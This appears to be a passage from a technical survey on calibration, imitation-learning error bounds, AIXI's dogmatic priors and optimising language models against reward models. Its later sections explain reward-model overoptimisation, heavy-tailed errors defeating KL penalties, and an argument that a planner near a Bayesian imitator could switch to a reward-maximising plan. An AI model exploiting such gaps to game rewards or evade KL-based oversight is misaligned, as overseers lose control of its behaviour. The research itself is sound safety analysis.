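The base-rate forecaster fails at the first step. The benchmark rule is to carry an umbrella only when the pressure is low. The forecast on those days is 20%, but it rains on 38% of them. The forecasts predict an average loss of 0.13 for this rule, but its actual loss is 0.04. A user who trusts the forecasts carries an umbrella every day and loses 0.08. The barometer forecaster passes all three steps.

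An omnipredictor doesn't have to belong to the benchmark class, so it can resolve the conflict between models A and B. Model A was better for a clinic with a threshold of 50% and model B for one with a threshold of 10%, but log loss had to rank one above the other. Together, the models' recommendations at different thresholds identify the high-risk group. A forecaster that is right on average for that group and for all patients must also be right on average for the low-risk group. If it gives everyone in a group the same forecast, its forecasts equal the true risks, 60% for the high-risk group and 8% for the low-risk group. Both clinics then do at least as well with it as with either model.

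Like regret, the omniprediction guarantee is relative to the benchmark class. If no rule in that class uses the barometer, the base-rate forecaster can be an omnipredictor.

### What is hard, and which restrictions help

Gopalan and colleagues show that, in general, no finite sample of past cases is large enough to measure the calibration decision loss of forecasts. Suppose a forecaster uses a million different values, all very close to 50%. In one world, every outcome is a fair coin toss, so the forecasts are almost perfectly calibrated. In another, each value always comes with the same outcome, fixed in advance by a coin toss, so a user who learned which values go with which outcomes would never guess wrong. The two worlds look the same until some value appears twice, which typically takes more than 1,000 cases. If the forecasts can be any number in a range, a value may never repeat.

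Gopalan and colleagues therefore compare the best response only with rules from a chosen family of adjustments to the forecasts, rather than with every possible adjustment. The amount of data required depends on the family's VC dimension, d, which here is the largest number of forecasts that its members can divide between two actions in every possible way. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about d/ε² cases are enough to measure the loss to within ε, and any method needs at least about √d cases.

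| Adjustments allowed | Ways of choosing when to act | VC dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Never lower a higher forecast below a lower one | Above a single cutoff | 1 |
| Cross each level only a limited number of times | Within at most r intervals | 2r |
| Change no faster than the forecast itself | Any set of separate values | Unlimited |
| Any | Any | Unlimited |

Surprisingly, requiring smooth adjustments doesn't make measurement feasible in the third row, because the user's decision can still jump at a threshold. For example, a smooth adjustment can send 31% to 50.1% and 32% to 49.9%, so a user with a threshold of 50% would act at 31% but not at 32%. Measurement becomes feasible again if the losses also change smoothly with the forecast.

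An algorithm from 1955 called pool adjacent violators also repairs the error for adjustments that preserve the order of the forecasts. It replaces each forecast with the observed frequency, then merges neighbouring groups wherever a higher forecast has a lower frequency. Suppose forecasts of 10%, 20% and 30% are equally common and the event follows in 5%, 30% and 20% of cases. The algorithm changes them to 5%, 25% and 25%. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the result is nearly as good as any order-preserving adjustment for every bounded proper loss at once. The result is therefore an omnipredictor with these adjustments as its benchmark class. It can't add information that the original forecasts lack, such as a barometer reading.

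For other families, they reduce both measurement and repair to agnostic learning, which means finding a rule that fits the data nearly as well as the best rule in a class, even when no rule in the class fits well. An efficient method for agnostic learning gives an efficient omnipredictor. This settles the question only for families that have such a method.

In *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, Tang, Wu and colleagues (2025) study outcomes that are quantities, such as the return on an investment. An investor who minds large losses disproportionately needs more than a forecast of the average return. The forecaster can predict the averages of m features of the return, such as its square, chosen so that every user's loss is a weighted sum of them. Some families of losses need a very large or even infinite number of features.

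They prove that checking decision calibration then takes at least about √m cases if users always take the exact best response. With many features, the boundary between two actions can separate almost any set of forecasts from the rest, so a bias could be hidden in any of these sets. Decision-calibrated forecasters still exist, such as one that always predicts the average outcome, but the known methods for correcting an informative forecaster depend on finding such biases.

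The difficulty disappears if users respond smoothly, choosing each action with probability proportional to exp(−β × forecast loss). With β = 100, a user facing two actions picks the one with the higher forecast loss 27% of the time if the forecast losses differ by 0.01, and 0.7% of the time if they differ by 0.05. Compared with always picking the better action, this adds at most 0.0028 to the expected loss per two-action decision at this β, judged by the forecasts. The data required for checking and correcting the forecasts then depends on the number of actions and the tolerance, but not on m. A larger β reduces the added loss but makes the response less smooth.

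Gopalan and Hu report a similar tradeoff for yes-or-no events. Smooth calibration error changes little when the forecasts move slightly, and a moderate sample is enough to estimate it. But if users add random noise to the forecasts before acting, an error of ε guarantees only that their regret is of order √ε, so an error of 0.0001 may allow a regret of around 0.01.

### Losses outside the guarantee

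Forecasts that are decision calibrated for one list of losses can leave a user whose loss isn't on the list worse off than having no forecasts. Suppose two equally common groups of patients have risks of 20% and 40%, and a forecaster swaps them. A clinic that treats anyone with a forecast risk above 10% treats everyone. The average forecast among its patients is 30%, which matches their true average risk, so the forecasts are decision calibrated for this clinic. Its decisions are also right, because both groups' true risks are above 10%.

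A second clinic loses 0.3 for an unnecessary treatment and 0.7 for a missed case, so its treatment threshold is 30%. It treats the group whose true risk is 20% and leaves the other untreated, for an average loss of 0.26. Treating everyone would have lost 0.21, and treating only the other group would have lost 0.16. The problem could not be detected from the first clinic's records if they contained only its average predicted and actual losses.

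Full calibration, or decision calibration for all losses with two actions, would have ruled out this error. But both guarantees assume that a user's loss depends only on the action and the outcome. If a drug is more dangerous for patients with kidney disease, the hospital needs the forecasts to be right for those patients, and errors for them can be offset by opposite errors for other patients with the same forecast. Multicalibration helps if the groups chosen for it include patients with kidney disease. Zhao and colleagues also stress that their guarantee covers the hospital's average loss over many patients, not the loss for any one patient.

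Like Hutter's bound, all these guarantees weaken as the largest possible loss grows. If losses can reach H, the excess loss from miscalibration can be as large as H times the calibration decision loss.

For the rare disaster described earlier, with a true probability of 10^−6, a forecast of 10^−8 and a loss of 10^7, the expected calibration error is just under one in a million. The inequality above then limits the average excess to about 20 per round, while the actual average is 9. Bringing the limit below 1 would require showing that the expected calibration error is below 5 × 10^−8, which is far too small to measure with a test of a million cases. If losses have no upper limit, the inequality gives no bound for any nonzero calibration error.

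## Decisions that lead to cases never scored

The guarantees so far assume that the user's decisions affect neither the outcomes nor which forecasts are scored. The bank mentioned earlier breaks this assumption because it can score forecasts only for the loans it makes. Suppose it lends when the forecast chance of default is below 10%, and it forecasts 5% for a group of applicants whose true default rate is 20%. It lends to them, many of them default, and its log loss rises. If it forecasts 20% for a group whose true rate is 5%, it refuses them all and never sees any evidence against the forecast. The bank's forecasts can therefore be perfect for the loans it makes while it turns away good customers every year.

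When actions affect later observations, only forecasts about the path taken can be scored against outcomes. Choosing well also requires good forecasts about the other paths. An imitator avoids much of this difficulty because copying a demonstrator doesn't require comparing the available actions. A log-loss guarantee can therefore limit what the imitator does, though sometimes only very weakly.

### A bound over the whole course

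Developers usually train an imitator on recorded demonstrations. At each step the imitator gives a probability to every possible action, and its log loss is the negative log of the probability it gave to the action the demonstrator took. A course is the full sequence of observations and actions in, for example, one drive from home to work. Let P be the distribution over courses when the demonstrator acts, Q the distribution when the imitator acts, and D the KL divergence KL(P‖Q).

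The environment responds to a given action in the same way whoever takes it, so its response probabilities cancel in the ratio of P to Q. D is therefore the sum over steps of the divergence between the demonstrator's and the imitator's action probabilities, averaged over the demonstrator's courses. If the demonstrator always does the same thing in the same situation, D is the imitator's expected log loss per course.

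Now take an event that the demonstrator never causes, such as driving off a bridge, and let q be the probability that the imitator causes it. Keeping only the record of whether the event occurred cannot increase the KL divergence, so

D ≥ 1 × ln(1/(1 − q)), and hence q ≤ 1 − e^−D.

The demonstrations don't test the imitator after it leaves the demonstrator's path. The bound still holds because the imitator can leave the path only by taking an action the demonstrator would not take there, and any probability it gives to such actions raises its log loss on the path. Once the imitator has left, the bound allows for the worst possible outcome. An imitator that copies the demonstrator perfectly in a share e^−D of courses and heads for the bridge in the rest meets the bound exactly.

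| D (nats per course) | Highest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 10 | 99.995% |
| 69 | All but 10^−30 |

If D is 0.01 nats, the event can happen in about one course in 100. If D is 69 nats, roughly the limit when the truth has a prior weight of 2^−100, the event can happen in almost every course. Averaged over a course of a million actions, 69 nats is 0.00007 nats per action, which would look like nearly perfect imitation.

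The same 69 nats is much more useful as a total over many separate courses. Suppose a Bayesian mixture learns from 6,930 independent demonstrations of one task, and the demonstrator's policy has weight 2^−100. The mixture's average divergence per demonstration is at most 0.01 nats. If developers stop the learning at a randomly chosen point, the resulting imitator has at most a 1% chance of causing the event in its next course.

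The bound weakens slightly if the demonstrator sometimes causes the event. With D = 0.01 and a demonstrator who causes it in 0.1% of courses, the imitator can cause it in up to about 1.4%.

### Compounding error

Older analyses of imitation started from the error rate per step. Suppose the imitator takes a wrong action with probability ε at each of T steps along the demonstrator's path, and the loss at each step is at most 1. An error at the first step might leave a car in a ditch for the whole course, for a loss of T. An error at the second step would lose T − 1, and so on. The expected total loss is then about T²ε/2.

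Ross and Bagnell published the classic version of this argument in 2010. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) gives their limit as T²ε, where T is the number of steps and ε is the error rate. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.01%, the limit is 100, a tenth of the most that a course could lose. The loss can actually grow with the square of the number of steps, even in a problem with only three states.

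This problem motivated interactive methods such as DAgger, in which the imitator acts and the demonstrator says what they would have done in each situation it reaches. If no single mistake adds more than μ to the total loss once the demonstrator takes over, the guaranteed loss over T steps grows with μT instead of T². This helps only when the demonstrator could recover from the mistake, as when a car drifts out of its lane but not when it drives off a bridge.

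*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows that an imitator trained on log loss often needs no such help. Like the bound above, its analysis compares whole courses. Suppose the demonstrator drives and the imitator is asked for an action at every step, and let ρ be the probability that they disagree at least once. ρ is the same whichever of them drives, because they follow the same path until they first disagree. The imitator's extra loss is therefore at most Rρ, where R is the maximum loss over a whole course.

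A simple case shows why the number of steps can drop out. A deterministic policy that would disagree with the demonstrator somewhere in 1% of courses has a 0.99^n chance of matching all of n demonstrations, whether each has ten steps or ten thousand. For a deterministic demonstrator whose policy is one of N candidates, Foster and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ,

extra loss ≤ 8R ln(2N/δ)/n.

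With R = 1, N = 2^100 candidates and δ = 5%, the limit is 584/n, so 58,400 demonstrations reduce it to 0.01. The limit can still grow with the number of steps, because R grows if every step has its own loss, and N grows if the imitator learns a separate rule for every step.

| | One rule shared by all steps | A separate rule for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed maximum loss per course | 1/n | T/n |
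| A loss of up to 1 at every step | T/n | T²/n |

Neural networks normally share their parameters across steps, so they belong in the first column. Foster and colleagues also prove that no interactive method can improve on the log-loss rate in this column without further assumptions about the policies. If the demonstrator acts partly at random, the bound generally shrinks only as 1/√n.

Experiments tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, with rewards scaled so that longer runs did not count for more. The imitator's shortfall did not grow with the length of the run, and in the game it shrank slightly.

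### Imperfect models and imperfect demonstrators

The result also assumes that the candidates include the demonstrator's policy. Suppose a demonstrator makes trips of 1,000 steps each, with 99.9% of the trips in France, where people drive on the right, and 0.1% in Britain, where they drive on the left. The imitator can't see which country it is in or remember what it did a moment ago, so it can only learn a fixed probability of driving on the left at each step.

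| Chance of the left lane per step | Expected log loss per trip (nats) | French trips with at least one wrong lane |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.9 | 63% |
| 0.001% | 11.5 | 1% |

The first policy has lower log loss because the demonstrator chooses the left lane in 0.1% of all steps. A policy that always kept right would choose the wrong lane only on the rare British trips, but its log loss would be infinite.

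In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove that this is a general problem. They compare distributions over whole courses by squared Hellinger distance. If the best available policy is at distance ε² from the demonstrator, training on log loss can select one at a distance of order Tε², capped at a constant. Every training objective that sums a separate loss for each step has this weakness, including the standard objective for language models, which treats each word or word fragment as a step.

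The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid the factor of T, but the known method for using that information requires an impractical optimisation. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, even for a simple family of linear models. When each step has only two options, an efficient algorithm can divide the factor by any constant chosen in advance, though this takes more computation.

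A demonstrator who makes mistakes causes a different problem, even if the class of policies is right. Suppose the demonstrator takes a wrong action by chance in 1% of steps, and the learner aims to do as well as a version of the demonstrator that makes no mistakes. Only about one in 23,000 demonstrations of 1,000 steps will be free of mistakes. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the number of recordings the learner needs can grow exponentially with the number of steps, at this same rate. If the learner instead acts for itself and asks the same demonstrator about each situation it reaches, the number of rounds needs to grow only with T². These results assume that the learner knows the rate and type of the mistakes.

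Sriraman and colleagues offer this as a reason why language models often learn more when a teacher model comments on the student's own attempts. They tested such a method on modular addition and school mathematics problems. It did about as well as training on the teacher's recorded answers when the teacher was accurate, and much better when the teacher was noisy.

Under the conditions above, a low divergence from the demonstrator is sufficient for good performance, but not necessary. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) describes work in which students matched a teacher's accuracy while assigning very different probabilities to the next word.

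### Why continuous actions are harder

If a demonstrator turns a steering wheel by exactly 3° and the imitator turns it by 3.01°, their action distributions do not overlap and D is infinite. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, explain that this is why Foster and colleagues' guarantee does not carry over to most robots. The guarantee's error measure treats any difference between two deterministic actions as complete disagreement, and no learner can match the demonstrator exactly from a finite set of demonstrations.

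Robotics researchers therefore measure how far apart the actions are, but a small distance can grow. If the deviation doubles at each step, a thousandth of a millimetre becomes a metre after 20 steps.

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen even in systems where disturbances die away by themselves, not only in unstable ones such as a pole balanced on a hand. Their proof uses two possible systems, each with its own demonstrator, and too few recordings to tell them apart. An imitator that did nothing would be stable in both systems, but it would not match either demonstrator. Any smooth, deterministic policy that matches the recordings well makes at least one of the systems unstable, so its errors in that system grow exponentially with the number of steps.

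More complicated policies can avoid this result. But in unstable systems, no method that learns only from recordings avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Sufficiently varied demonstrations remove the problem even for simple imitation, as long as the demonstrator's own corrections keep the system stable.

Most current robot policies predict a chunk of several actions from one observation and carry them out before using another. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for a class of smooth systems, the error can grow as 2^T over T steps if the policy reacts to the newest observation at every step. With chunks of k actions, the growth is at most of order (k + 1)^(T/k), provided that the policy predicts the whole chunk accurately. For T = 20 and k = 10, this reduces the factor from about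 a million to 121.

Chunks help mainly because their actions are based on older observations, which come from before the most recent errors and so are closer to what the demonstrator saw. Chunks also leave fewer decisions to get wrong, but this is a smaller part of the benefit. Lazzati and colleagues prove the same limit for a policy that chooses a new action at every step from an observation k steps old. The table shows success rates on two sets of simulated tasks and one especially difficult task.

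| Tasks | Newest observation | Chunks of actions | Delayed observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% |

On several tasks, policies with nearly equal prediction errors on held-out demonstrations had very different success rates. Delay alone does not explain the results on Tool Hang. Lazzati and colleagues think chunking also works like averaging several predictors, each using an observation of a different age. When they varied the delay at random, success on that task rose to 71.8%.

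Chunks help less when the system is unstable, because an error can cause damage before the policy next observes the system. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) recommends adding small random disturbances while the demonstrator acts, so that the recordings include recoveries. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) also attributes many imitation failures to missing data, and warns that a low loss on held-out demonstrations does not guarantee success at the task.

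### AIXI and the untested alternative

Unlike an imitator, a planner has to predict what would happen if it acted differently. The standard theoretical example is AIXI, an agent that Hutter defined by extending Solomonoff induction to include actions. Each of its hypotheses is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces its observations and rewards. AIXI takes the action with the highest expected future reward under the mixture of these hypotheses, with later rewards discounted.

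According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments using AIXI's prior weights. Another agent may do better in any particular environment.

The prior depends on the choice of universal computer, as in Solomonoff induction. *Realism about the external world* (2026) notes that the probabilities from any two universal computers stay within constant factors of each other, so for prediction, a poor choice can loosen the log-loss bound but never make it infinite.

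Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that AIXI's behaviour has no such protection. Their main example is a "dogmatic" prior that makes AIXI follow any computable policy one cares to choose, such as doing nothing. Scale the value of all future rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and choose a small number ε. The construction has three steps:

1. Start with an ordinary universal mixture.
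2. Add an environment that behaves exactly as this mixture predicts while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever once it departs from it.
3. Give the added environment a weight of 1/2 and the original mixture a weight of ε/2.

The result is still a universal prior, because every computable environment keeps a positive weight. With ε = 0.01, the agent is 99% sure that departing from the policy means zero reward forever. It therefore expects a value below 0.01 from any departure, however good that departure would actually be. The agent follows the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

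Observations never weaken this belief. While the agent does nothing, the added environment and the original mixture make the same forecasts, so their relative weights stay at 100 to 1. The agent's forecasts along its path are therefore as good as the original mixture's, and no test of log loss or calibration on that path could reveal the false belief.

If any reward followed a single departure, the agent would incur an extra log loss of ln 101, or 4.6 nats, and drop the belief. The log-loss bound easily allows for this, but the agent never departs because it expects the result to be ruinous. Leike and Hutter make the more general point that AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes but not of those it doesn't.

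The same construction undermines the usual claims that AIXI is optimal. Legg and Hutter proposed measuring an agent's intelligence by its average reward over computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the weights come from its own prior. If AIXI has a dogmatic prior and the weights come from a different one, its score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible. Some choices of weights also give a policy of doing nothing a score close to the highest possible.

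AIXI is also Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for any policy there are computable environments where it earns more reward than other policies.

Leike and Hutter's theorem shows that dogmatic priors exist, but not that they are common or that anyone would choose one. Ruling them out requires a principled way to tell natural universal computers from unnatural ones, and Leike and Hutter say that none is in sight. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* gives a partial answer, which is that any class of computers suited to induction must not be free to assign arbitrary weights. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still cites the dogmatic prior as a reason why AIXI may never come to act optimally. Milder errors don't require a contrived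 prior. The error made by the bank at the start of this section required only a forecast that was 15 percentage points too high.

Leike and Hutter suggest making the agent explore, or making it optimistic about actions it hasn't tried. Either would fix the dogmatic agent's behavior if its belief were false. But if the belief were true, the agent would lose everything by experimenting once, and it couldn't tell from its earlier observations which case it was in. Letting a trusted mentor do the exploring, as in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026), can reduce this risk. Forecasts that make an untried action look too good cause the opposite problem by encouraging a planner to try it.

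### Detours in Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues ran an early test of whether accurate prediction along familiar paths extends to other paths (*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, 2024). They trained transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on routes through Manhattan. Each route listed a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as "north" or "south-west". The map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One model learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks.

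All three models did extremely well on the usual tests. Nearly 100% of their predicted next turns were legal, and 96% to 99% of the routes they produced for new pairs of places were valid. The first model found the true shortest route 97% of the time.

Vafa and colleagues then sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a random legal one, as if the driver had met a closed road. A valid route to the destination always remained. The table shows the share of the model's routes that were still valid.

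| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% of turns | 50% of turns | 75% of turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Altered shortest | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

Shortest routes contain no wrong turns, so the first model had seen no examples of recovering from one. Random walks cover many more situations, and the model trained on them coped much better. All three models scored almost the same on whether the next turn was legal, so that score did not reveal the difference.

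Vafa and colleagues use a variant of Connect Four to show how little that score can mean. Players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until the board is full. A forecaster that always gives each column a probability of 1/7 names a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

They also drew the street map implied by the random-walk model's routes. The map had nonexistent flyovers and streets pointing in impossible directions. They concluded that the model was very far from having learned the real map.

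Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the same kind of model and concluded instead that it had learned the map and was using it. They could identify the taxi's current intersection from this activity with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at another intersection, the model usually gave the correct turn for the new position.

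The model lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns, and in unfamiliar conditions the pattern for the true position becomes weak enough for a wrong one to replace it. The problem is worst when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its destination. These situations make up 0.1% of those in routes like the training data, but 5.4% of those in the test that produced the distorted map.

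Beckmann and colleagues also ran a harsher detour test. 75% of the time, they forced the model to take its least likely legal turn, until it had just enough moves left to reach the destination. The random-walk model succeeded on 63% of routes, and on 72% when the researchers kept strengthening the signal for its true position. The models trained on shortest routes and altered shortest routes succeeded on 0% and 0.2%, respectively.

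Changing the training objective can also help. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) introduced a method that also trains the network to predict its own next internal state. All the models in its comparison scored 100% on next turns, but some handled detours better than others. When Beckmann and colleagues trained two smaller models on random walks, the one with this method succeeded on 78.5% of routes in the harsher test and the one without it on 77.5%. The choice of training routes made a far larger difference, and the team suggests adding long rides that are still far from their destination.

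## Optimising against a model that predicts well

Vafa and colleagues had to force detours on their Manhattan models to expose the errors. A policy that takes whichever action a model scores highest exposes such errors without forced detours, because it tends to pick actions that the model overrates.

Suppose a model forecasts the chance of success for each of 1,000 actions. It is exactly right about 999 of them, and the best of these succeeds 90% of the time. The remaining action always fails, but the model gives it a 99% chance of success.

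| How the user picks an action | Average excess log loss (nats) | Average forecast error |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.0046 | 0.001 |
| Highest forecast | 4.6 | 0.99 |

Averaged over all actions, the model's excess log loss is about the same as that of the forecaster who said 11% instead of 14% for rain. Yet a user who takes the best response to the model's forecasts always picks the failing action and gives up a 90% chance of success. The square-root bound limits the average forecast error to 0.048 for an action picked at random, but it gives no useful limit on the error for the one action that the search selects.

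Underestimates do less damage than overestimates. If the model badly underestimates the value of the best action, the user takes the second-best and loses only the difference between them.

Even if a model's errors average zero, the highest score is likely to be an overestimate. Suppose the true values of the 1,000 actions and the model's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The highest score is then about 4.6 above the average, and half of that is error. The chosen action is worth about 2.3 more than average, compared with 3.2 for the best one. Choosing by score still achieves 71% of the possible gain, so the harm depends on how the errors are distributed as well as on their average size.

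### Learning a reward from comparisons

The models that developers most often optimise against are reward models, which give each answer from a language model a score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt, usually from a base model, and pick the one they prefer. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, describe the standard recipe. It assumes that a person prefers answer a to answer b with probability

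1/(1 + e^−(r(a) − r(b))),

where r is an unknown reward. A lead of 1 gives a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a lead of 5 gives 99.3%. Developers fit r by minimising log loss on the recorded choices, then train the language model to produce answers with high fitted rewards.

Log loss is proper, so with enough data and a suitable class of reward functions, the fitted reward differences approach the true ones for the kinds of answers that people compared. But large differences are hard to measure. If the true difference is 5, a model that estimates it as 10 has an excess log loss of only 0.027 nats. Huang and colleagues' guarantees therefore contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of rewards. Answers that the base model rarely gives are a bigger problem, because the comparisons hardly ever include them.

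### When a small reward error limits regret

A low average error alone does not guarantee that the policy maximising the fitted reward performs well. Suppose the base model gives a worthless answer, with true reward 0, with probability δ, and the reward model scores that answer 1 and scores every other answer correctly. The mean squared error is δ, which can be arbitrarily small, but if every other answer scores below 1, the policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives the worthless answer.

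To get a guarantee, one has to know how far the new policy moves from the base policy. Write π(a) and π₀(a) for the probabilities that the new and base policies give to answer a. The coverage coefficient C is the average of π(a)/π₀(a) over answers drawn from the new policy. If the mean squared reward error on the base policy's answers is ε², the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

average error on the new policy's answers ≤ √(C × ε²).

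If the base policy in the opening example picks uniformly among the 1,000 actions, ε² is 0.00098. A policy that always picks the overrated action has C = 1,000, so the bound is 0.99, which equals the error. Reward models estimate rewards only up to a constant, so Huang and colleagues prove their version for differences between two answers.

The model may underrate the policy one would like to match and overrate the one the search finds, so regret is at most the sum of the bounds for the two policies. A small error ensures low regret if the base policy covers both well. With a typical error of 0.001, each bound is 0.001 when C = 1, 0.032 when C = 1,000, and 1 when C is a million. Since nobody knows in advance which policy the search will find, the plain guarantee requires good coverage of every policy the search might choose. To make ε² small, the analysis also requires bounded rewards and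 a true reward function in the fitted class.

### The KL penalty

Developers usually try to keep the new policy close to the base policy with a KL penalty. They maximise

average fitted reward − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where a larger β keeps the two closer together. The best policy multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one.

The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. An imitator's log loss controls KL(demonstrator‖imitator), which is an average over what the demonstrator does. The penalty controls an average over what the new policy does, so it is infinite if the new policy ever does something the base policy never does. It is finite for behaviour that the base policy produces rarely, such as a harmful event once in a million answers.

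| KL divergence from the base policy (nats) | Highest possible probability of the event |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 9.5% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 13.8 | 100% |

Huang and colleagues argue that the penalty is too weak because it grows with the logarithm of π/π₀, whereas the error bound depends on the ratio itself. In their example, developers have n comparisons. The base model gives a decent answer, worth 0.5, half the time. It gives each of two rare answers with probability 1/(2n), one worth 1 and the other worth 0. All its other answers are worth 0. With n = 1,000, there is a 14% chance that neither rare answer appears in the data. In that case, log loss does not depend on the rewards assigned to the two rare answers, and the fitted reward may rank the bad one above the good one.

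If that happens and β is 0.05, the KL-penalised policy gives the worthless rare answer 96% of the time. Huang and colleagues add a penalty proportional to C, and with the same β their policy gives that answer only 0.5% of the time. Raising β to about 0.145 would make the KL-penalised policy give the decent answer 94% of the time, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no value of β works well. With their penalty and a suitable β, regret against any chosen policy depends on how well the data cover that policy, and no longer on how well they cover every policy the search could find.

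### Heavy-tailed errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if extreme rewards are not rare enough. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than e^(−ct) as t grows, for every positive c. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) model the fitted reward as true utility plus an error. They prove that if the base policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy.

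The construction raises the total probability of all rewards above t to 10/t and keeps their relative probabilities the same. This adds at least about 10 to the average reward. The table compares a heavy tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e^(−√t), with a light tail, where the chance is e^(−t).

| t | New chance of exceeding t | KL, light tail (nats) | KL, heavy tail (nats) | Rényi divergence, heavy tail (nats) |
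|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 9.7 | 0.67 | 5.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 10.0 | 0.092 | 86 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 10.0 | 0.0099 | 977 |

If the reward distribution has a heavy tail, the KL divergence falls towards zero while the gain in reward stays the same. If the extreme rewards come from errors, true utility need not rise at all.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes true utility grow without limit. This can fail without independence, as in a case Kwa and colleagues describe. Utility is normally distributed and the error is light-tailed and zero on average, but the reward model is uncertain only about answers of middling quality. Selecting for ever higher scores then yields answers of average utility, because the highest scores come from large errors on middling answers.

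Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, and the rewards looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the best of these in 1% of answers would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only 0.026. The search could not cover all sequences, and the tail of the total reward is only indirect evidence about the tail of the error. Earlier experiments nevertheless found that true quality eventually falls as optimisation continues, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors in those reward models depended on utility.

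Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, confirm the weakness and propose replacing KL with a Rényi divergence, which penalises large probability ratios much more strongly. At order 2 it equals ln C, the logarithm of the coverage coefficient. The last column of the table shows that this penalty rises steeply as the policy shifts towards rarer rewards. If the reward's tail shrinks like e^(−t^θ), they prove that a Rényi divergence of D limits the increase in average reward to order (D + constant)^(1/θ). This bound prevents the reward from being inflated without limit but doesn't ensure that true utility rises.

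The experiments used a small reward model to train a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and a stronger reward model to stand in for true quality. Raising the size of each reward to a power between 6 and 10 created heavy tails without changing the ranking of answers. With a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, that score typically rose and levelled off. Every penalty had the same weight. Since a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence, some of the improvement may come from a stricter penalty rather than a better-shaped one.

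A simpler way to limit the search is to draw n answers from the base model and keep the one with the highest reward. No event can then become more than n times as likely as it was under the base model. With n = 100, a one-in-a-million event has a probability of at most one in 10,000. The KL divergence from the base model can reach about 3.6 nats, and a policy limited only to that divergence could give the same event a probability of 31%.

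### A Bayesian imitator as the base policy

So far the base policy has been one that developers trust, but in practice it is a model trained to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, argue that a policy can be close to such an imitator without being close to the people it imitates. If people never take some action and the imitator takes it 1% of the time, the imitator's excess log loss is only 0.01 nats. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has no KL penalty, yet its KL divergence from the people's policy is infinite.

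Their main theorem shows how a capable planner could exploit this. The imitator is Solomonoff's mixture, with programs that predict people's actions. The argument has these steps:

1. Choose a simply described event that has never happened before.
2. For every program in the mixture, there is a variant that behaves identically until the event happens and then follows a plan that earns nearly the highest possible reward.
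3. The variant needs only Δ extra bits. They describe the event, the reward function, a search for the plan and one number that the search uses.
4. Before the event, each program and its variant make the same predictions, so no amount of past data changes their relative weights.
5. When the event happens, the variants still hold a share of at least about 2^−Δ. The mixture therefore gives every course of action at least that fraction of the probability that the plan gives it.
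6. A policy that switches to the plan has a KL divergence of at most about Δ bits from the mixture over its whole remaining lifetime.

The last two steps use the same inequality that limits a Bayesian mixture's log loss to ln(1/w). If Δ is 100, the variants barely affect the quality of the imitation, but a lifetime budget of 69.3 nats is enough to follow one of them completely.
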